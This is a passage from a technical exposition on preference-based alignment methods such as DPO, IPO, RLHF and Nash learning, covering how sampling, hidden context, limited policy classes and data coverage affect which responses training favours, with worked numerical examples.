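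IPO avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption, but it still gives each response a single score. In the three-way cycle with uniform μ, every Borda score is one half, so the optimal policy is the reference policy. Later work builds on IPO where the Bradley–Terry model seems too restrictive. For example, *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends it to maximise one preference probability while limiting another, such as the probability that a response is the more harmful of two.

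### How the sample decides the winner

DPO has a similar condition at its optimum. Let r be the implicit reward. Setting the derivative of the population loss to zero gives

Σ_{y′} μ(y′) σ( r(y) − r(y′) ) = B(y).

When all pairs are equally frequent, this is the classical result that a fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts exactly as many wins for each item as the item had. The predicted win rate is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher observed win rate gets a higher reward. For any μ, DPO's implicit rewards therefore rank responses by Borda score, as IPO's do. DPO matches the win rates with a logistic curve, while IPO uses a straight line.

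In the 60–40 example with equally frequent comparisons, B has the most wins, so the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, as it did in the earlier example where B beat C 99% of the time. Swamy and colleagues compare reward models to Copeland's voting rule, which normally counts how many rivals a candidate beats by a majority. That rule would choose A. But their formula adds up win margins, which is Borda's rule.

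Now suppose μ is (0.475, 0.475, 0.05), so C rarely appears. The table gives the results for both sampling distributions, with a uniform reference policy, β = 0.1 and unlimited data. Each cell lists A, B and C in that order.

| | All pairs equally often | C rarely sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Borda score | 0.567, 0.633, 0.300 | 0.553, 0.478, 0.215 |
| DPO policy | 5%, 95%, 0% | 96%, 4%, 0% |
| IPO policy | 33%, 65%, 2% | 66%, 31%, 2% |

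The annotators' opinions are the same in both columns. B's advantage comes entirely from its unanimous wins over C, which count for less when C is rare. A has the highest Borda score whenever C makes up less than 20% of the sample. A developer could therefore switch the trained model's top-ranked response between A and B by adding or removing responses that nobody wants it to produce.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no fixed μ makes IPO favour the Condorcet winner for every set of preferences. But for any particular set with a Condorcet winner, some μ does. Sampling the winner very often is enough, because every other response beats it less than half the time, though a developer would have to know or estimate the winner in advance. Reproducing the majority's full order is harder, and for some preferences without cycles, no μ achieves it.

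Chen and colleagues also identify a condition under which μ cannot change the order. Preferences are strongly transitive if, whenever the majority's order is i, j, k, i beats k at least as often as i beats j and as j beats k. The 60–40 example violates this condition because A beats C 60% of the time, while B beats C every time. Under strong transitivity, a response higher in the order does at least as well against every opponent, so its Borda score cannot be lower under any μ. This keeps μ from changing the order in DPO as well as IPO. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are both strongly transitive.

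If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, DPO has an advantage over IPO because its population optimum does not depend on the sampling distribution μ. Suppose three responses have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 0.1. If 80% of sampled responses are the weakest one and the rest are split evenly between the other two, IPO makes the first response 4.1 times as likely as the second. If 80% are the strongest one and the rest are again split evenly, IPO makes it 5.1 times as likely. DPO makes it 1,024 times as likely in both cases. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that sampling good responses more often can widen IPO's gaps between them and so reduce variety.

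### Hidden context

An annotator's choice often depends on factors missing from the reward model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call these factors "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They include the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed and random errors in their judgment. Theorem 3.1 of the paper shows that a regularised Bradley–Terry fit to equally frequent comparisons combines preferences across these contexts by Borda's rule.

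Their example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users have well-off families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers utility by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by 20 units for the rest. Including it raises average utility by 3.2 units, but users reject it in 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

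The fit does rank responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average utility are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response (Theorem 3.2). The grant violates this condition because opinions about it vary much more than opinions about ordinary advice.

The reward learned from comparisons can rank responses differently from their average utility even when the majority agrees with the average. In the 60–40 example, let the larger group value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the smaller group value them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4, so the majority's order and the order of average utility are both A, B, C. If each pair is compared equally often, B still gets the highest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utility, even from unlimited comparisons.

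Borda's rule also lets voters gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A falsely ranked B last, B's points would fall from 140 to 80, and A would win with 120.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then looked for hidden context in Anthropic's dialogue data, where some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response above a safe one in 52.4% of cases, and one trained on the harmlessness labels did so in 3.7%. A model trained on both sets of labels, with no indication of which was which, did so in 25.1%.

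Their remedy is to predict a distribution of rewards for each response. Scoring responses by the bottom 1% of this distribution lowered the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without this cautious scoring, the same model's rate was 32.1%, worse than the standard model's. DPO's implicit reward is a single number, so it does not provide such a cautious score.

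A distribution for each response does not show which opinions belong to the same people. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) train a set of policies or reward functions, each fitted to a different subset of mutually compatible preferences. Their method does not require knowing which group each annotator belongs to, but someone must later choose which policy to use for each user.

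### How much users can lose on average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far such methods can fall short of the best average utility. In their model, each user has utilities u between 0 and 1 and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(k(u(y) − u(y′))). A larger k makes choices follow utilities more closely. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. The permitted policies are those within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. DPO and RLHF are equivalent in this model, so they have the same distortion.

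Some loss is unavoidable. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

If users choose the best possible response over the worst 99% of the time, k is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. To see why, suppose 10% of users value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values that response at 0 and the others at 0.048. The special response is worth 0.1 on average and each of the others about 0.043. Yet it wins only half of its comparisons, because the logistic curve flattens out and a strong preference raises the win rate less than proportionally. The other responses also win half of theirs, so the special response cannot be identified from the data.

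Without a KL limit, the distortion of DPO and RLHF is at most the square of this bound, or about 5.5 at k = 4.6. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in k. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example in which μ is very different from the reference policy. In a numerical version with k = 4.6, a 4% minority of users values response b at 1 and responses a and c at 0. The other 96% value c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0. On average, a is worth 0.21 and b is worth 0.04, and 70% of users would choose a over b. Against c, however, b wins 4.9% of the time and a only 4.6%. If c makes up 99% of the sampled responses, the fitted reward is higher for b than for a. If the reference policy almost never produces c, the KL limit keeps the trained policy mostly on a and b, and training shifts it towards b.

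The reward gap in this version is only about 0.026. At β = 0.1, DPO would make b about 1.3 times as likely as a, so the full loss appears only when β is much smaller. Gölz and colleagues compare methods at a fixed KL divergence, which allows β to be as small as necessary. They leave open how large the distortion can be when μ equals the reference policy, the choice Rafailov and colleagues recommend for DPO. If developers do not draw the two responses in a pair independently from the same distribution, the distortion of RLHF has no limit. Datasets that always pair a response from a large model with one from a small model do not meet this condition.

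### Training again on the model's own responses

Developers often repeat preference training, using comparisons of the latest model's responses and sometimes making that model the new reference. Chen and colleagues analyse this loop for IPO and report parallel results for DPO. In each round, the reference policy mixes the current policy with the original reference, and μ mixes the current policy with a fixed source.

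If each round uses the current policy as its reference, the effect of the preferences compounds. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer one of two responses and β is 1. Each round of DPO multiplies the odds of that response by 4, so five rounds multiply them by 1,024, the same as a single round with β = 0.2. For strongly transitive preferences in which each response has a strict advantage over the next, Chen and colleagues prove that repeated IPO eventually puts all the probability on the top response. Mixing some of the original reference into each new one prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still come very close to it.

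Cycles can also make repeated training unstable. Consider a three-way cycle with two-thirds majorities, where the reference policy is uniform and fixed and all comparisons come from the current policy. By Chen and colleagues' formula, IPO becomes unstable when β is below about 0.096. If the policy slightly favours A, the next round favours C, which beats A, and the round after that favours B, which beats C, so the policy keeps circling. The same linear approximation gives a threshold of about 0.38 for DPO, whose fitted rewards respond four times as strongly to small changes in win rates. Drawing some comparisons from a fixed source lowers the threshold.

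Simulations on preferences built from real ratings showed the same patterns. The simulations applied the exact formulas for thousands of rounds and did not train language models, so they show how the loop behaves in the long run if every round reaches its optimum.

### Nash learning

One can also make the von Neumann winner the goal of training. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, first train a preference model that reads two responses together and predicts which one a person would choose. They then look for the policy π that maximises

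min_{π′} P(π ≻ π′),

its win rate against the strongest opponent π′. This describes a game between two policies, and the solution is its Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. In the version they use for training, both players also pay a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy, which makes the equilibrium unique. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces this goal to earlier work by Yuanhao Wang, Qinghua Liu and Chi Jin.

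The main theoretical advantage is that the goal does not depend on μ. With unlimited data, the preference model learns the true probability for each pair however often the pair appears, whereas fitting a reward means trading accuracy on some pairs for accuracy on others. For the 60–40 example with a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the equilibrium is 64% A, 31% B and 5% C, whether or not C is rare in the data. With finite data, the preference model will still be less accurate on pairs unlike those in its training data.

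IPO is closely related, but its optimum is the best reply to a fixed opponent, μ, while a Nash policy is the best reply to itself. As Wei and colleagues recount, Daniele Calandriello and colleagues showed in 2024 that minimising the IPO loss on fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium through self-play. The loop that Chen and colleagues study has the same equilibrium as its fixed point if the reference stays fixed and all comparisons come from the current policy. Their instability result shows that a policy that jumps to the best reply in every round may never reach that equilibrium.

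Munos and colleagues therefore take smaller steps. In their Nash-MD algorithm, the current policy plays against a mixture of itself and the reference policy. After T steps, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, this bound falls below 1 only after about 800 exact steps, but it applies to the latest policy. Many older methods for such games guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, and storing many language models takes a lot of space. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also finds a possible stability problem in online IPO and changes the updates to fix it.

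Because the game is symmetric, Swamy and colleagues train a single policy to play both sides. Training two opposing policies is often unstable and requires keeping both in memory. Their method samples several responses from the policy, compares them with one another and rewards each response with the share of comparisons it wins. On simulated control tasks, this usually needed less data than learning a reward model. With cyclic preferences, it consistently found the von Neumann winner, while the reward-model method always ended with a deterministic policy.

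Nash learning gives up much of what made DPO attractive, because the policy has to generate new responses throughout training and a preference model has to compare them. The experimental gains for language models are modest so far. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and used PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat the RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons, but other versions won between 28% and 56%. The researchers warn that this is not a fair test, because the two approaches rely on different learned models.

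They also argue that a Nash policy better reflects the diversity of people's preferences. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size produce a cycle of preferences. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the Nash policy without a KL penalty gives the three responses probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%, while maximising a reward selects a single response. The contrast is much weaker with a KL penalty. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, DPO would give the responses probabilities of about 45%, 23% and 32%.

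The argument also depends on the cycle. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the von Neumann winner always gives that response. In the college example, it would leave out the Pell Grant just as a reward-based policy would. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest possible distortion in their model, 2.34 at k = 4.6, with or without a KL limit. This guarantee relies on people choosing more randomly when they care less, so the data carry some information about how strongly they feel.

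### When a single reward is good enough

A single reward is often adequate if cycles are rare, and experiments by Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that they are. The researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities, and converted score differences into preference probabilities for sets of four responses. For each pair, they chose at random which quality to compare, which makes cycles possible. They found 118 cyclic sets and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. The preferences were constructed from scores rather than collected as people's choices between responses, and the counts leave out sets that were transitive but not strongly so. Still, cycles were rare even though the quality compared varied from pair to pair.

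For strongly transitive preferences, DPO gets the majority's order right under any μ that covers all the responses, though the sizes of the gaps may be wrong. If some reward explains the preferences exactly, Swamy and colleagues point out that the response with the highest reward is also the von Neumann winner, so Nash learning without a KL penalty would choose the same response. Neither result protects a minority with strong preferences, as the Pell Grant example shows. It has only two options, so its preferences are strongly transitive.

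Munos and colleagues give an example where maximizing average reward and winning comparisons favor different policies, even though the Bradley–Terry model is true. Three responses have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must give the first response exactly twice the probability of the second. The highest average reward is 0.73, from a policy that gives the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third. A policy that always gives the third response averages only 0.69 but wins 50.5% of comparisons against the first policy. Without the restriction, both goals would select the second response.

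## When the model cannot represent the ideal policy

The restricted policy in Munos and colleagues' last example was artificial, but real language models are restricted too. Even a network with ten billion parameters has far too few to set the probability of every response separately, as a tabular policy class can, so changing any parameter changes the probabilities of many responses.

The equivalence between DPO and two-stage RLHF assumes a tabular policy class. Both methods can still find the optimal policy π* in a smaller class that contains it. If the class does not contain π*, both return suboptimal policies, which may differ.

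### The rewards a policy can express

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe the problem geometrically. Each setting of the network's parameters gives a policy, and each policy has an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). A reward function can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for every prompt-response pair. The implicit rewards form a surface in this space, with no more dimensions than the network has parameters. For a tabular policy class, the surface contains every reward function, up to an additive constant for each prompt. For a smaller class, the true reward usually lies off the surface.

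Suppose that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward r*. Proposition 1 of the paper states that the population DPO loss is lowest at the point r on the surface that minimises

Σ n(x, y, y′) KL( p*(y ≻ y′|x) ‖ p_r(y ≻ y′|x) ),

where n is the number of comparisons of each pair, p* is the true preference probability and p_r is the one that r implies. DPO therefore projects the true reward onto the surface. The same kind of projection occurs when no reward explains the preferences, but here a reward explains them perfectly and only the network falls short.

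If r* is on the surface, the counts n do not matter, because every divergence can be zero at once. Otherwise, improving the fit on one pair can worsen it on another, and the counts determine which pairs fit better. For linear rewards and log-linear policies, Nika and colleagues show that this conflict does not arise if the reference policy is also log-linear and combinations of the policy's features reproduce all of the reward's features.

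### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues' main example has one prompt and three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second response is the best. The policy has a single parameter, θ:

π_θ = (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1) / (e^θ + e^(−θ) + 1).

Training starts at θ = 0, where the three responses are equally likely. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are (βθ, −βθ, 0). The policy can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely, so it cannot represent the true rewards.

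Now suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses. Their rewards differ by 1, so annotators choose the first 73% of the time. DPO matches this rate by setting βθ to 1, which makes the implicit rewards (1, −1, 0). Under these rewards, the first response would beat the second 88% of the time, but it actually does so 27% of the time. The few comparisons that involve the second response carry too little weight to correct the error.

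The expected reward of the policy works out to

2 + (e^(−θ) − 1) / (e^θ + e^(−θ) + 1),

which is below the starting value of 2 whenever θ is positive. DPO's θ is 1/β, so DPO lowers the expected reward at every β. (Gopalan and colleagues prove their general results for large β, where they can treat the surface as flat. In this example it is exactly flat.)

Maximising the KL-regularised objective with the true reward makes θ negative instead. A positive θ lowers the expected reward and adds a KL penalty, so it is worse than θ = 0. Near θ = 0 the expected reward is about 2 − θ/3 and the KL divergence is about θ²/3, so for large β the objective is highest near θ = −1/(2β). The table shows the exact results at β = 1.

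| Policy | θ | First | Second | Third | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO | 1.00 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.995 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |
| Optimum of a tabular class | – | 24% | 67% | 9% | 2.58 |

RLHF with an accurate reward can never lower the expected reward, whatever the policy class. The starting policy is always available and has no penalty, so any policy that beats it on the objective must have at least as high an expected reward. DPO has no such guarantee outside the tabular case. More data would not help in this example, since the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons labelled according to the true reward.

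For any smooth policy class and large β, Gopalan and colleagues approximate the RLHF solution by

θ* ≈ θ₀ + (1/β) F⁻¹ g.

Here θ₀ is the starting point, g is the gradient of the expected reward there, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the KL divergence grows as the parameters change. This is a natural-gradient step, which measures distance by how much the policy changes rather than how much the parameters change. In the example, g = −1/3 and F = 2/3, so θ = −1/(2β) again.

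DPO's error depends on how uneven the comparisons are. If the two pairs that include the second response are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction only when more than about 65% of the comparisons are between the first and third responses. If all three pairs are equally common, DPO sets θ to about −0.43/β, which is close to the RLHF solution for large β.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that following the gradient to increase the KL-regularised objective is the same as following the gradient to reduce the average squared error in implicit reward gaps between pairs of responses from the current policy. RLHF, like DPO, therefore fits the true reward as well as the policy class allows, but it weights pairs by how often the policy would produce them, while DPO weights them by how often they occur in the dataset. The two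 methods nearly agree when the compared responses are independent samples from the reference policy, the reward gaps are small and the policy does not move far.

### AuxDPO

When the policy class is restricted, many different rewards lead RLHF to the same policy. In the three-response example with large β, θ depends almost entirely on the difference between the first two rewards, so raising both equally or changing the third barely affects it.

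AuxDPO, Gopalan and colleagues' modification of DPO, uses this freedom. It adds to each response's implicit reward an adjustable number δ, which can vary only in directions that leave the RLHF solution unchanged. In the example, δ must be the same for the first two responses and can be anything for the third. The combined score can then fit all three preference probabilities exactly. θ depends only on the gap between the first two responses and becomes −1/(2β), however rarely they are compared. At β = 1 the expected reward is 2.20, which is better than the starting policy's but below RLHF's 2.42 because the method relies on the large-β approximation. After training, developers discard δ and keep the policy.

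AuxDPO did better than DPO throughout the experiments. Before preference training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of the questions correctly in MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. Training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on part of MMLU-Pro instead raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. The researchers also measured how often three models ranked a preferred response above a rejected one, on two benchmarks and with both kinds of training data. AuxDPO improved this accuracy more than DPO did in all twelve cases.

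None of these runs included two-stage RLHF, so they do not show that AuxDPO moves a language model towards the RLHF solution. The theory also fits large networks poorly. The constraint on δ uses one gradient for each response in the dataset, and each gradient has an entry for every trainable parameter. With billions of parameters and a hundred thousand responses, these gradients are almost certainly linearly independent. The only exact solution is then δ = 0, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. For large networks, Gopalan and colleagues enforce the constraint approximately, one batch at a time, and keep δ away from zero. The gains may therefore come partly from another effect of the extra variables, such as absorbing errors in the labels.

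### Limited policies and limited reward models

The three-response example gives RLHF the true reward. In practice RLHF has to learn a reward from the same comparisons, and its reward model may have limits of its own. Shi and colleagues compare the methods on the KL-regularised objective with unlimited data and exact optimisation:

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
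|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimum** | Both methods reach it | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy class does not** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

Their example of a limited policy is in effect the one-parameter policy again, now with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. This policy can avoid the bad third response only by giving up one of the good ones. At β = 0.1, RLHF does this and scores about 0.89 on the objective. DPO stays at the uniform policy, which scores 0.67, because moving towards either good response makes the fit to the comparisons worse. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy doesn't help, since the uniform policy is still the best fit.

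If the reward model has this restriction and the policy class is tabular, the result reverses. The reward model gives all three responses the same reward, so RLHF stays at the uniform policy, while DPO finds the optimum and scores 0.96.

When both the policy class and the reward class are limited, a wrong reward model can help RLHF. In another of the paper's examples, the only available reward model assigns the three responses rewards of 0.1, −0.1 and 0. This breaks the tie between the two good responses, and RLHF scores 0.73 to DPO's 0.67.

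If the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy, even when it is wrong. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, a reward model with the same restriction as the policy would learn (1, −1, 0) from the comparisons, and the second stage of RLHF would then return DPO's policy. RLHF avoids the mistake only if its reward model can represent something that the policy cannot.

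Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last layer and output. RLHF did better with the weak policy, and DPO did better with the weak reward model. Their version of DPO collected new comparisons during training, and the "strong" reward model was the true reward itself, so the results illustrate the theory without showing which case is typical.

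### Why a reward may be easier to learn than a policy

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why two-stage training tends to do better even when the reward model and the policy are built from the same network. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it.

To make the comparison fair, both routes used DPO's loss and Pythia models summarising Reddit posts. Offline DPO trained on the human comparisons. The two-stage route fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and applied DPO to the best and worst of these according to the reward model. Its win rate was 10–12 percentage points higher than offline DPO's at every dataset size tested. Tripling the number of prompts in the second stage added almost nothing to this win rate, which is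 evidence against the idea that the two-stage route does better only because it has more training examples.

Their preferred explanation is that the reward is a simpler function than the policy, and that networks learn simpler functions from less data. In the earlier example with the sequences A, BC and BD, a reward model only has to learn that the finished responses are worth 0, log 2 and log 4. The policy also has to learn the value of the partial response B. At β = 1 that value is log(0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4), or log 2.8, which depends on the reference policy's probabilities of following B with C or D as well as on the rewards.

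If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when the reward is as complicated as the policy, and two tests fit this. In the first, summaries were only two words long, so there was little to plan and the policy was simple. The two-stage route gained about one point. In the second, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular reference summary. To score summaries this way, a model would need to know the reference, so it could also write a good summary. The two-stage route gained nothing. The first result may have another explanation, because there are far fewer two-word summaries and the comparisons may cover them better.

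Shi and colleagues try to prove that learning the policy takes more data than learning a reward model does. They find no difference when each response is a single action and the reward and policy share the same features, which supports the earlier doubts about Nika and colleagues' bounds. They do find a difference when responses have two tokens and only k of d features affect the reward of the first token. From n comparisons, a reward model restricted to k features can have a squared error of order k log d/n. DPO's error is at least of order d/n, because the value of the second token spreads the signal over all the features. With d = 1,000, k = 10 and a million comparisons, these rates are about 0.00007 and 0.001.

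We can conclude less from this proof about ordinary reward models, because the faster rate requires searching over every possible set of k features, which quickly becomes impractical. For a practical method, their bound is of order √(k log d/n), or about 0.008 in this example, which is worse than DPO's. They prove DPO's lower bound only when n is at least of order d², and in that range the practical method's bound is never better. Their experiments give more direct support. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models did better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

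### How well implicit rewards generalise

Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO generalises to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward model. An explicit model scores a response using the network's final hidden representation, a list of numbers summarising the prompt and response, while DPO uses token probabilities. Researchers can train both models from the same network, on the same data and with the same loss, and compare how often each ranks a new pair of responses correctly.

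Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit reward models with DPO's implicit reward using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. On held-out pairs from the training distribution, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3 points on average and by up to 7. The difference also affected training. A DPO-trained Gemma 2B had a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. Two further rounds of DPO raised this to 13.9% when an explicit model labelled the new pairs and to 11.1% when the implicit reward was used instead.

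Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attributed much of this gap to implicit reward models' greater reliance on wording. They trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both reached perfect accuracy on the original wording. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly.

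The cause is how one training step changes the rewards of other responses. In an explicit model, a response's reward rises if its hidden representation is closer to that of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one. A paraphrase of the preferred response usually has a similar representation, so its reward rises too. An implicit model raises the probability of particular tokens, which lowers the probability of other tokens that would fit the same place. A paraphrase often uses those other tokens, so its reward can fall. In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues prove that training an implicit model never changes the reward gap between two tokens missing from the training data. Its accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%, while an explicit model can rank them well if the representations capture meaning.

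Six models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern on ordinary data. Explicit models trained on UltraFeedback were more accurate than implicit ones on ordinary test pairs and on paraphrased and translated responses, but implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code. The result on mathematics and code partly conflicts with Lin and colleagues, who found that explicit models also did better when trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news. But people judge both kinds of summary on much the same qualities, so that change may be closer to paraphrasing than to a move from chat to mathematics.

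Razin and colleagues also tested the idea that implicit models do worse because they must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. The implicit model recognised correct routes in 99.3% of test pairs and the explicit model in 98.0%, although the implicit model could not produce any correct routes.

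Their Theorem 1 explains how this is possible. With a reward gap of log 4 and β = 1, correct answers need to become at most four times as likely. If the reference policy is right once in a million attempts, the trained policy can separate correct answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be right only four times in a million.

The result is a problem for Swamy and colleagues' explanation, which seems to predict an advantage for the explicit model on such a task. But it may be a special case. When the reference policy almost never succeeds, a partial answer has almost no value until it is nearly complete. At a success rate of one in a million, for example, its value is only log(1 + 0.000003). The policy then has little to learn beyond checking the finished answer. In summarisation, the policy also has to learn the values of partial responses, which can vary widely.

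### Are large models close to tabular?

These limits may hardly matter in practice because modern networks are so flexible. Yang and colleagues assume this in their theory. They expect an overparameterised network to come close to the ideal log-ratio on every pair in the dataset, though they do not measure how close.

The reply is probably right about the pairs in the dataset. Razin and colleagues' implicit models fitted all their training pairs in the agreement and Hamiltonian-cycle tests. Unlike the one-parameter policy, a network that can set the margin of each training pair separately can fit one pair without fitting another worse.

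A network that fits its training pairs can still behave differently from a tabular policy. A tabular policy trained on the agreement data would leave the relative probabilities of the paraphrases unchanged, so their implicit rewards would tie and accuracy would be 50%. The real networks had enough parameters to fit the training data but scored 2%, because sharing those parameters across responses moved the paraphrases' relative probabilities in the wrong direction. For large models, the more serious problem seems to be how training changes responses outside the dataset, and extra capacity may not fix it.

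Limited capacity is a more plausible problem when developers train only part of a network, as they often do to save memory. When Gopalan and colleagues increased the share of layers they trained from 25% to 100%, accuracy generally rose, with smaller gains beyond 75%. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was particularly clear when they trained only the last layer, or only small added matrices (LoRA adapters) within it, as one would expect if those restricted models could not express the reward. AuxDPO's lead under full fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the exact constraint would then prevent δ from varying.

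## What a fixed dataset leaves undetermined

In a fixed dataset, annotators have compared only a tiny share of the possible responses. The DPO loss contains no information about the rest, even if the policy class can represent every distribution.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the reference policy gives with probabilities 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. If developers sample 50 pairs from this policy, there is a 37% chance that C never appears. Suppose C is absent, A wins 80% of its comparisons with B, and β is 1. The DPO loss is then lowest when the margin of A over B is log 4. Since the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, every policy with π(A) = 4π(B) reaches this minimum. These policies include (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.04, 0.01, 0.95). The second gives C 95% of the time, although the dataset has no comparisons involving C.

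*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states the general result that offline DPO has only one solution if preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model and the sampling distribution gives every response a positive probability. Otherwise, it can have solutions that give the sampled responses arbitrarily little probability. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (ICML 2025) applies this to DPO's equivalence with RLHF, noting that the RLHF optimum is only one of many minimisers of the DPO loss. It traces the problem to the Bradley–Terry model, whose maximum-likelihood estimate is not always unique, and proposes an energy-based model whose estimate is always unique. A training loss adapted from this model consistently did better than DPO on open benchmarks. But a unique estimate can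 still be wrong, because if no annotator has judged C, any value that a method assigns to C comes from the method's assumptions.

Which minimiser DPO reaches depends on the path training takes through the policy class. If the policy has a separate logit for each response and starts at the reference policy, gradient descent on the A–B comparisons never changes the logit of C. Training then ends at a sensible policy, about (0.794, 0.198, 0.008). In a neural network the responses share parameters, so updates from the A–B comparisons also change the logit of C, and the loss does not correct this change.

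### What a reward model knows about C

The same comparisons also fail to determine a reward model. They fix A's reward at log 4 above B's but allow any reward for C. The policy (0.04, 0.01, 0.95) is the exact optimum for a reward function that fits the comparisons perfectly and puts C about 7.1 above A. If the first stage of RLHF learned this function, the second stage would return the same bad policy.

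Developers usually clip or normalise a reward model's scores. Suppose the scores must lie between 0 and log 4, with A scoring log 4 and B scoring 0. C can then score at most log 4, the same as A. Even if C mistakenly gets that score, the KL-regularised optimum gives it a probability of only 1.6%. The KL penalty keeps this probability low because the second stage computes the penalty on the policy's own samples, so it applies to every C the policy produces. The DPO loss, by contrast, depends only on the probabilities of A and B.

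This protection is weaker when the limits are loose or β is small. If scores can range from 0 to 2, B scores 0 and β is 0.1, mistakenly giving C a score of 2 raises C's probability to 90%.

### Coverage and pessimism

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past decisions, have a measure for how well data cover a policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply it to preference data. For a policy π and sampling distribution μ, the coverage coefficient is

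κ(π) = E[ π(y|x)/μ(y|x) ],

with the responses y drawn from π. It equals 1 when π and μ agree, and it grows as π favours responses that the data rarely contain. If μ is the reference policy of the example, a policy that always gives A has a coefficient of about 2, and one that always gives C has a coefficient of 100.

The coefficient κ(π) limits how much a fitted reward's error can grow when the policy changes. If the root-mean-square error over sampled responses is ε, the average error over responses from π is at most √κ(π) × ε. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.14 for the policy that always gives A and 1.0 for the policy that always gives C.

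Guarantees differ in which policy's coefficient they contain. *Coverage of every policy* is the largest coefficient of any policy that training might produce, here 100. *Coverage of one good policy* is the coefficient of a single policy we would be happy to match, such as always giving A. In the theorems that Huang and colleagues discuss, the amount of data needed is roughly proportional to the coefficient, so the first kind of guarantee would need 50 times as much data in this example.

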